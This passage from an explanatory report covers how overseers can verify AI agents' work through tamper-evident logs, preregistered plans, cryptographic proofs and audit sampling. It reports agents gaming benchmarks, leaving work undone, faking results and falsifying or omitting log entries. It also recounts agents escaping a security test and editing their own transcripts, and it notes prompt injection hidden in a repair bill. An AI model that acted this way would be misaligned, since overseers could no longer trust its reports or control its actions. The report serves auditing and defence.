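The company acknowledged the problem and later developed a stricter test. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested a newer version of the approach on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. The average speed was 3.13 times that of the standard software, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

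These loopholes were different from the memory flaw. In some tasks the correct outputs were so small that a wrong answer could fall within the test's rounding tolerance. In others the outputs barely changed with the inputs, so a kernel could skip much of the calculation. The new test varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in several ways. Lange and colleagues also used language models to check kernels for faults before running them. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of fault, so they can help screen kernels but can't replace the test.

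The original kernels still need careful review. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a later comparison with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel the archive listed as correct. If they found that it exploited the test or merely called the standard software, they rejected it and examined the next fastest.

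The insurer can avoid much of this risk by accepting nothing but data from its agent. A file of marks can't interfere with the scoring program's memory unless the program has a serious security fault. The insurer should still test the program with deliberately bad files before relying on it. For example, if a file with 200 missing marks scores better than the complete one, the program probably leaves unmarked claims out of the total, and the agent could raise its score by not marking the hard claims.

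### Checking more than whether the program ran

An agent that can't interfere with the scoring may still have done less work than it promised. Programs usually return exit code 0 when they finish without crashing, even if they did the wrong task. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ABE-Ralph, a framework that guides and checks agents as they try to reproduce published machine learning research. Before a run starts, a contract lists the required parts of the method, the data, the comparison methods and the measure of success.

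ABE-Ralph then makes three checks. The numerical check compares the agent's result m for the main method and b for the comparison method with the published results m* and b*. It requires that

sign(m − b) = sign(m* − b*) and |m − m*|/|m*| ≤ ε,

so the same method has to win, and its result has to be within a relative tolerance ε of the published one. The logical check compares the code and logs with the contract to find shortcuts, such as results typed into the program. The structural check analyses the code to confirm that it contains the required components.

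Yu and colleagues report that 93% of 30 runs executed robustly, but 17 of the 30 (57%) had at least one of the failures they looked for. In 16, the agent left part of the work undone. In six, it quietly weakened the experiment, for example by training for less time, and in five it replaced an essential part of the method. One agent couldn't get a text generator to work, so it substituted a program that looked up exact matches, which produced the expected scores without any training.

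Removing the numerical check lowered the framework's average score by only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.6 points for the structural check and 5.5 for the logical check. This fits other evidence that agents can produce plausible numbers by the wrong method. The 57% is uncertain because Yu and colleagues counted a run as clean if it passed all three checks, so they would have missed any shortcut that the checks didn't recognise. On the other hand, their failures include two cases where the agent merely saved a correct result under the wrong name.

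The insurer could write a similar contract requiring its agent to open the full policy and the damage report before deciding a claim. The insurer's document system can log which files the agent opens. If the log shows that the agent opened the policy for only 1,300 of the 2,000 claims, the other 700 decisions need review, even if the agent marked them all correct.

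## Keeping logs that reveal later changes

A log of the files an agent opened or the runs it started is good evidence only if nobody can edit it later without leaving a trace. A hash of the finished marks, as described earlier, can reveal only changes made after it is stored. An agent may work on 2,000 claims for days and could change an early mark before the file is complete. To reveal such a change, the logging program has to protect each entry immediately after writing it.

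### Linking each entry to the one before

The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The insurer's log might begin like this, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 0001: refused, marked incorrect | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Claim 0002: paid €840, marked correct | 7c1e | b25a |
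| 3 | Claim 0003: paid €2,300, marked correct | b25a | 19f4 |

The program calculates each entry's hash from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Suppose the agent later changes the mark in entry 1 to "correct". The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, e803, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. If the agent also puts e803 into entry 2, the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the b25a in entry 3, and so on through the log.

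An agent that can write to the whole log can change an entry and then recalculate every later hash. Recalculating 2,000 hashes takes a fraction of a second, and the rebuilt chain is as consistent as the original. The last entry is even easier to change because no later entry contains its hash.

The insurer can prevent this by regularly copying the latest hash to a place the agent can't write to, which is called anchoring. If the compliance department has stored 19f4 and the rebuilt chain has a different hash at entry 3, the log has changed. A stored hash covers only the entries up to that point, so with hourly anchoring, an agent that takes control of the log can still rewrite up to an hour of entries without detection. The insurer also needs a backup of the log, because the hash can't restore the original entries.

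### Checking one entry in a long log

Suppose a customer disputes the refusal of claim 0001 and wants evidence that the log entry is original. To check it against the latest anchored hash, the customer would need data from every later entry in the chain. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter.

For a log with four entries, the program first calculates their hashes, h₁ to h₄. It then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the two results to get a single root:

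h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. The insurer anchors the root. To check entry 1, the customer needs only that entry, h₂ and h₃₄. The customer calculates h₁, combines it with h₂ to get h₁₂, combines that with h₃₄, and compares the result with the anchored root.

Doubling the log's length adds only one hash to the proof. For 2,000 entries, a proof needs 11 hashes, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 352 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes.

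### Three designs for AI agents

The simplest precaution is to keep the log on a different machine from the agent. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that does this. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which allows or refuses it and adds the decision to a hash chain. Kodathala assumes an attacker can place any text in front of the model, for example in an email, and so may get it to request almost anything. But the agent has no password or key for the gateway's machine, so it can't edit the log. A person with full access to that machine could still rebuild the chain, and only an external anchor would reveal the change.

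The gateway takes 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds per decision, including the policy check and the database writes, but it can log only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left the built-in tools switched on in two agent programs, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, assume a stronger attacker, who takes over the machine that runs the agent. Nothing can make the entries written after that point trustworthy, so the system tries to protect the earlier ones. It chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them, combines the new root with the previous one and publishes the result on a blockchain. (A public blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain, and that is very hard for any one party to rewrite.)

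The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often each layer of protection revealed it:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With blockchain anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
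| Showing different logs to different people | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone missed changes to the final entry, as expected. It also can't expose someone who keeps two versions of the log, because each version is internally consistent. An anchor can, because only one version matches the published root. The perfect scores hold only if the attacker can't also replace the stored roots.

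The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry, compared with 20.3 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Roughly one entry in a hundred took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the program was signing a blockchain transaction. With one entry per claim, logging the insurer's 2,000 claims would take about 0.7 seconds. These measurements come mainly from simulated workloads.

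*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a similar system but doesn't measure its overhead. The proposal responds to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Brömme, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their own transcripts. Anchoring would have protected only what the system had recorded before the tampering. Brömme also warns that an attacker in control of the recording program can hide the real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

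### Whether a public blockchain adds anything

Anchoring need not be expensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in groups of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main blockchain but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, anchoring the insurer's 2,000 entries would cost about $138 on the main blockchain or five cents on the cheaper network.

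The benefit depends on who might later dispute the log. If the company that sells the agent keeps the log, the insurer can store the hashes itself. If a regulator might suspect the insurer of rewriting the log, an outside timestamping service can sign each hash with the date. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for recording agents' runs that combines such timestamps with a Merkle log. Brömme accepts that a timestamping service or an independently run log could replace the blockchain.

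A blockchain's advantage is that the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. That could matter if two companies' agents do business and the companies later disagree about what happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain for such disputes, but think write-once storage is enough for internal audits and a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They didn't test the blockchain against these alternatives. For the insurer, a blockchain adds almost nothing that a trustworthy outside party couldn't provide. It also doesn't store the log, so if the insurer loses the entries, the published hash shows only that a log once existed.

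### Fixing the plan before the work starts

Hashes can also reveal changes to decisions made before the work starts. In October, the insurer could write a plan that says it will count every claim that arrives in November, explains how its program will score them, and limits the agent to one attempt. It would then publish the file's hash, which is called a commitment. The plan stays secret until the insurer reveals it, provided the file includes a long random string. Without one, somebody could guess a short plan and check the guess by hashing it.

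Some AI researchers already work this way. For *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the researchers hashed the system, data files, scoring program and hypotheses before producing any output on each external test, then ran the test once. When they found a flaw in their measurements, they wrote a dated amendment before reading any results from the affected test. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) describes a stricter check for two of its studies, where the software opened the test data only if the researchers had committed their plan and left it unchanged.

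A commitment needs a reliable date. For *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers published the hash of their plan, but only their private repository records when they froze it. Readers can confirm that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but not that it existed before the results. This is a particular problem with AI experiments, which are so easy to repeat that researchers may be tempted to register their plans after running them, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out.

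One solution is to register a test that nobody can run yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol in March 2026 for models that didn't exist yet, and later tested six of them. The insurer gets the same protection if it commits its plan in October, before the November claims exist.

### How often people follow registered plans

Medicine has used commitments of this kind for two decades. Researchers register a trial's main outcome, such as survival after one year, before they enrol the first patient. Leading medical journals made this a condition of publication in 2005. The practice spread in psychology from about 2011 and is usually called preregistration there.

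Many researchers depart from their plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles, nearly all about medical research, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. These aren't rates of misconduct, because many of the articles didn't report whether the researchers had disclosed the change. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 (26.7%) of a later sample of 285 trials. The most common was a different time of measurement, and in 13 trials a secondary outcome had become a primary one.

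Psychologists don't seem to do better. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a review of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52% left out registered hypotheses and 57% added new ones. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, or 28% of its small sample, followed their plan or disclosed every deviation. An earlier study with the same method found that 18% of papers in the journal *Psychological Science* did so.

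One reason is that few people compare the paper with the plan. *The Uptake of Preregistration* also cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, where only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration in their reports. Sending reviewers the registration details may not be enough, because a trial that did this at medical journals didn't reduce discrepancies. An overseer can automate much of this comparison for an agent. The launcher that checks the scoring program's hash before each run can also check the list of claims against the committed plan.

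### Counting every run

A committed plan exposes selective reporting only if the overseer knows about every run. If the agent can try ten batches on an unmonitored machine and submit the best, as in the earlier example, its report will still appear to follow a plan that allows one attempt.

Medicine shows the value of a list that researchers don't control. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) used the files of ethics committees, which have to approve a trial before it begins. Of 347 trials approved in 2016, 20 (5.8%) were unregistered, 33 (9.5%) were registered late and 71 (20.5%) had no public results 8.5 years after approval. Eighteen were neither registered nor published, so a search of registries and journals would have missed them.

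The server that runs the scoring program can keep a list of the agent's runs. It should write an entry when each run starts, because an agent could stop a disappointing run before it finishes. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI research agents that counts every audit that starts, even if it is never completed, against a fixed error budget, which limits the total chance of a false pass.

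The number of attempts can change the insurer's decision. Suppose the insurer accepts a 5% chance of passing an agent whose true rate is exactly 93%. With one batch of 2,000 claims, the agent needs about 1,879 correct decisions to pass. With ten batches, the insurer could allow each a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which raises the requirement to about 1,890. The agent's 1,884 correct decisions would be enough to pass if that was its only batch, but not if it was the best of ten.

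### What an intact log leaves open

An intact hash chain shows that the entries haven't changed since the program wrote them. If the agent marked a wrongful refusal as correct from the start, the chain preserves that false mark.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a hash chain can pass verification even when the log was falsified as it was written. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false logs. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

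Logs can also omit events without any interference. Dai and colleagues ran another coding agent, SWE-agent, as released. When the model sent several tool calls at once, or a call with an invalid argument, the software rejected the reply and did not record the reply or the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the logs looked complete.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no check of an agent's own log can rule out missing actions. An agent that took only permitted actions could produce the same log as one that also took a forbidden action and left it out. Any check that reads only the log must give the same result for both, so if it confirms that all the actions were permitted, it is wrong about the second agent. Signatures and anchors don't help, because the missing action was never in the log. Proving a violation is easier, since one reliable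 record of a forbidden action is enough.

### Who should write the entries

An overseer needs log entries from a source other than the agent, ideally the tool or server that carried out the action. For example, a payment system records the amount it paid, whereas the agent may get the amount wrong or make one up.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that executes tool calls signs a receipt for each one, using a key that the model can't access. A checker then compares the model's statements with the receipts. In tests with planted errors, it caught 94% of references to tool calls that had never happened and 88% of misstated counts, and took less than 15 milliseconds per response. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a similar design in which the software has no function for signing the model's own prose, so the model can't create a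 receipt by asserting something.

These receipts don't protect the insurer against whoever runs that software, which could be the agent's vendor. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, therefore proposes that the outside service receiving the call should sign the receipt and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. Creating a receipt takes a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, but services have little reason to issue them and, by Figuera's account, none did so in 2026. The log's operator could also return only ten of an agent's twenty receipts, all genuine. The owner wouldn't know about the other ten, but could find them by downloading the whole log.

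Overseers can keep a second record without waiting for outside services. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the agent software and the model, every program the agent started, and every file it changed. They then checked this record and the agent's log against each other. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It also found all 28 falsifications that the hash chain had missed. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

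The insurer should likewise compare its payment system with the agent's log to find both payments missing from the log and logged payments that the system never made. This works only if the agent has its own account. In an invented case that Zhao describes, the mail server shows four emails and the agent's intact log shows only three, but a person might have sent the fourth from the same account.

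## Proving that a computation was done correctly

Recomputing a figure usually takes as much work as computing it the first time. That is little work for a count of 1,884 marks, but a lot if the insurer wants to check what a large model did. Suppose the company that sells the agent advertises its score on 2,000 practice claims. To repeat the test, the insurer would need powerful hardware and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), which many vendors keep secret. Some ways of checking a computation take far less work than repeating it, and some also keep the weights secret.

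### Checking a product with random numbers

The simplest example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 test for checking the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Running a language model consists mostly of such multiplications. The standard method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations.

To check a claim that AB = C for n × n matrices, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If the claim is true, A(Br) always equals Cr. The three multiplications take about 3n² operations, so for n = 10,000 the check needs about 300 million operations instead of a trillion.

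For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
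| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

One round misses an error with a probability of at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof and applies the test to a product from a language model. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in some column k. With the other digits of r fixed, switching the kth digit from 0 to 1 changes an entry of Dr by a non-zero amount. That entry can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error. Twenty independent rounds all miss it with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

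The checker can also draw larger random numbers. If it does all arithmetic modulo a prime p, a single round misses an error with probability at most 1/p, as *Maverick* (2026) explains. With a prime near two billion, one round is enough for most purposes.

The claimed product must be final before anyone draws r. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) includes this requirement in its proof. In the example, someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could pass the test with any numbers in the second column of C. The checker also needs A and B, so a hash of secret weights isn't enough, as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out. When B is a single column, the check takes as much work as the multiplication.

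### Having two parties check each other

Refereed delegation works for any program that always gives the same result on the same input, but two parties have to run the program. Suppose the insurer pays two cloud companies to run the same million-step evaluation, and they report different scores. Each company has committed to a list of hashes, one for the program's state after each step.

The insurer, as referee, compares the two hashes for step 500,000. If they match, the companies diverged later; otherwise, they diverged earlier. The insurer then compares the hashes halfway through the remaining range and keeps halving it this way. After about 20 comparisons, it has found a step that both companies began in the same state but finished in different states. It runs that step itself to learn which company was wrong.

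Comparing scores from two companies works only if at least one of them is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their scores match and there is no dispute to settle. The honest company also needs a copy of the model, and Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider with secret weights won't share them. Rounding differences between processors can also make two honest companies disagree.

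*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea to deciding which of two models is better. The judge questions two competing provers, at least one of them honest, who may have more computing power or know the correct answers. Their help lets the judge decide more accurately while using fewer resources. If two vendors each tell the insurer that their own agent is better, they are natural candidates for the two provers.

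### Relying on a chip

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects the program and its data even from the machine's operator. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how an outsider can check what is running there. The outsider sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The processor returns a signed report, or attestation, with the nonce and a hash of the program's initial code and settings. The outsider then checks that

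- the signature comes from a genuine chip,
- the hash matches the approved version of the program, and
- the nonce is the one it just sent, so the report isn't an old one.

Bicakci's design is for public agencies that use a language model to assess grant applications. For each application, the system signs a record containing the time, the model's output, and hashes of the document, the model and the scoring rules. The insurer could ask for the same kind of record for each claim. The record would show that the approved model had received the right file and that nobody had altered the decision afterwards.

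The insurer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer to protect its signing keys and write sound firmware. It would also have to trust that attackers can't extract secrets from the chip, for instance by measuring how long its operations take. Song adds that the method ties users to particular chips and doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

An attestation also can't correct faults in the approved program or its input. If a claimant hides instructions for the model in a repair bill, the system may follow them and sign the result. Bicakci's design includes a check for such instructions, but Bicakci considers the problem open-ended and stresses that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

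### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used such proofs to verify models' test scores. The vendor first publishes a hash of the model's weights. For each test question, it produces a proof that the model with this hash gave this answer. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the answers with the correct ones and calculate the score. If the vendor wants to keep the answers secret, it can use a further proof to show that the score was calculated correctly.

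A customer can send the vendor a question and demand proof that the reply came from the same weights that earned the advertised score. This stops the vendor from advertising one model's score while serving a cheaper model.

To make a proof, software turns the model's calculation into equations, about 9.4 million for the small language model that South and colleagues tested. The prover commits to every intermediate value, and the protocol combines the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the checker compares them at a random point from an enormous range, it will almost certainly detect a false equation.

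As in Freivalds' test, the prover must fix its values before it learns the random point. Many systems calculate the point from a hash of the committed values, so the prover can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later. A dishonest prover could keep changing its values until it got a point that let a false proof pass, so designers make the chance of success extremely small. Song's calculation, for example, allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts.

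South and colleagues took 0.3 seconds to generate a proof for a network with 3,600 parameters (weights), but 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) for a language model with 250,000, which was tiny even by 2024 standards. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates. At that speed, proving one-token answers to 2,000 questions would take 64 days on one machine.

### What proofs cost now

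Costs have fallen sharply since then. These figures come from different hardware and cover different claims, so they show only the rough scale:

| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds |
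| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the zkLLM timings and compares zkLLM with a much faster method that gives weaker assurance. In 2025, a system called zkGPT proved the output of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

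Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the largest step so far, on 2 November. The work is manageable for Llama 4 Maverick because the model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the resources of running the model normally. The vendor also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

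By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token the model rates most likely to come next, which suits multiple-choice tests better than long replies. At about 110 tokens a second, proving the answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take a little over five hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that an optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard, and that a reply somebody has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

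Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random word choices. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If each of the insurer's 2,000 claims took one such request, the proofs would cost $128 and take about 51 hours on one graphics processor. An agent that reads long files and calls many tools would use far more tokens. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. It is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

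Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of a modified model, which uses whole numbers to avoid rounding differences between machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A proven score therefore applies to the whole-number version, so a vendor that serves customers the ordinary version can't rely on it.

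Song's FlashProve-Next instead checks randomly chosen parts of the ordinary computation, much as an overseer can recompute a random sample of figures. By default, it is designed to catch runs in which at least half of the computation is bad, so a provider could get away with skipping just under half every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Even at a less demanding setting, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

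Researchers are also working on proofs that a developer trained a model correctly. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the main proving work for a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a challenge covers only a tiny part of a training run.

In April 2026 Bicakci still considered zero-knowledge proofs too expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve has since shown that they are possible at that scale, but for routine work a factor of 70 or more is still a high price. The choice also depends on whom the insurer is prepared to trust:

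| Method | Work required | What the insurer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test | A small fraction of the original multiplication | Its own copy of the matrices, and random numbers that nobody could predict |
| Refereed delegation | Two full runs, plus one step by the referee | At least one of the two parties |
| Attested execution | One run on a suitable chip | The chip's manufacturer and the approved program |
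| Cryptographic proof | Roughly 40 to 95 times a normal run, in the 2026 systems | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |

The checking program deserves some attention, because an AI model may have helped write it. Claude helped build FlashProve, and according to Constantin, Anthropic had the main security guarantees machine-checked because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

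### Checking claims about data

The insurer may also want to check a statement about a data set, such as the vendor's assurance that its test claims cover a great variety of vehicles, damage and repairs. The support size is the number of different combinations that occur in the data, and entropy measures how evenly the claims are spread over them. For example, 1,024 equally common combinations have an entropy of 10 bits, and the entropy is lower if a few combinations dominate.

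Both quantities are hard to estimate from random samples, because a sample can easily miss rare combinations. With N possible combinations, the insurer would need roughly N samples. In 2018 Chiesa and Gur began to study how much an untrusted prover who knows all the data could help. Herman and Rothblum later found protocols for verifying the prover's claim with only about √N samples, as Du, Dwork and colleagues recount in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026). For a million combinations, that is about 1,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

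In these protocols, the verifier must keep some of its random choices secret. If the prover can see all of them, the best known protocol needs about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 in this example. The verifier's samples may also be confidential customer files, so Du and colleagues studied versions that limit how much the messages reveal about any one record. They found that under strict privacy limits, secret choices no longer help in protocols with a single exchange of messages. They also withdrew some claims from an earlier version of the paper because of an error.

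Some claims need even fewer samples. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier can use a fixed number of samples, however large N is, to confirm that data are far from evenly spread.

A coin-tossing game can give the insurer evidence that its claims data are spread unevenly across the possible combinations. The insurer secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the vendor a combination from a real claim or one picked at random, with every possible combination equally likely. The vendor then guesses which kind it received. If the real data differ from an even spread by a distance δ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, which is 95% for δ = 0.9 and 55% for δ = 0.1. If the insurer requires at least 16 correct guesses out of 20, that guesser passes more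 than 99% of the time when δ = 0.9 and about 2% of the time when δ = 0.1.

Checking the opposite claim, that the data are evenly spread, still takes about √N samples. The insurer already knows what an even spread looks like, so it could work out an honest prover's answers itself. If a protocol needed fewer samples, the insurer could play both roles and test the data alone, but researchers have proved that testing alone takes about √N samples. Canonne and colleagues showed that adding more provers with the same data doesn't remove the limit.

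All these results assume that the verifier's samples are random draws from the data in question. If the vendor chooses which claims the insurer sees, the guarantees no longer hold.

### Certificates for thousands of averages

An agent that analyses data may calculate thousands of averages and use each result to decide what to calculate next. If it keeps returning to the same data, it will eventually find patterns that exist there only by chance. The best methods for reliably estimating k averages chosen this way need a number of samples that grows roughly as √k.

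*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) shows that when an algorithm asks k questions about data, checking the answers takes far less data than finding them. The prover publishes its result and a certificate, which lists its answers to all k questions. The verifier reruns the algorithm, using the published answers in place of data, to confirm that it asks those questions and reaches that result. The verifier then checks all the answers on fresh data of its own. The published answers fix every question before the verifier looks at its data, so the questions can't depend on chance patterns in that data. The number of samples the verifier needs therefore grows only as log k.

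Hoeffding's bound gives the numbers. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, the average of n random samples differs from the true average by t or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nt²). For k averages, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most k times as large. To keep it below 5%, the verifier needs

n ≥ ln(2k/0.05) / (2t²).

For t = 0.02, a single average requires about 4,600 samples. Ten thousand averages require about 16,100, three and a half times as many, and a million require only about 21,900. If the requirement grew as √k, 10,000 averages would require 100 times as many samples as one.

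With 16,100 fresh claims, the insurer could reject a report if any of the 10,000 averages differed from its own by more than 0.02. It would reject a report of the true averages at most 5% of the time. It would have at least a 95% chance of catching a report with an average that was wrong by more than 0.04, a margin that allows for errors of up to 0.02 in the insurer's own averages.

The fresh data can come from the verifier's own customers. If a vendor produced its certificate with German insurance claims, a Portuguese insurer can test it on Portuguese ones. If the certificate passes, the result is valid for the Portuguese claims with high probability, even if the vendor used different data or cheated. A failure does not prove that the vendor was dishonest, because the two countries' claims may differ.

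The method reduces the data the verifier needs but not the computing time, because the verifier has to rerun the whole algorithm. The certificate also gets longer with every question. Ngo and Kim's result for randomised algorithms is more limited. It covers only algorithms that draw fresh randomness a fixed number of times, and it relies on an idealised hash function. They also proved that for some learning problems, a verifier in a broad class of such protocols has to ask an enormous number of questions, so there is no general shortcut for the computing work.

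### Correct calculations on bad data

For the insurer's 94.2%, a proof could confirm that the approved program read a file of marks with a certain hash and counted 1,884 "correct" marks out of 2,000. If the insurer supplies the list of claims and the proof includes that list's hash, the agent can't leave out 40 failures. But like a recount, the proof can't show whether the agent's marks are right.

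A FlashProve proof of the agent's written report would be even less informative. It would confirm only that the agreed model wrote "94.2%", even if the model had invented the figure. Tools can also supply bad data. If an outdated database gave the agent the wrong policy, the decision could be wrong even if every later step were correct. Song explicitly excludes the truth of such outside information from the guarantee.

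Test scores have the same weakness. A vendor could prove its agent's scores on ten sets of practice claims and publish only the best, or choose a set with few difficult claims. South and colleagues concede that a proven score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". They keep the choice of test set public because a customer can learn almost nothing from a score on an unknown test.

Ngo and Kim's certificates protect better against false data because the verifier supplies its own. But to check the 94.2% on fresh claims, someone other than the agent has to judge whether each decision was right. By Hoeffding's bound, the insurer would need about 4,600 files to check the rate to within two percentage points, more than twice as many as the agent handled. The bound requires so many because it allows for any values between 0 and 1. For a rate known to be near 94%, the usual formula gives about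 520 files, which would take 130 hours to read at fifteen minutes each.

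## Independent estimates and correction by audit sample

An insurer can read a random sample of files to estimate its agent's success rate without trusting the agent. But the agent's marks on all 2,000 claims contain useful information even if some are false. The insurer can instead start from the agent's 94.2% and use the sample to estimate how far that figure is from the true rate. Statisticians call this method the difference estimator.

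### Correcting the 94.2%

Suppose the agent finishes its marks and the insurer stores their hash. The insurer then draws 200 of the 2,000 claims at random. An experienced claims handler, the auditor, reads each file and judges whether the agent's decision was right:

| | Auditor: correct | Auditor: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: correct | 176 | 12 | 188 |
| Agent: incorrect | 0 | 12 | 12 |
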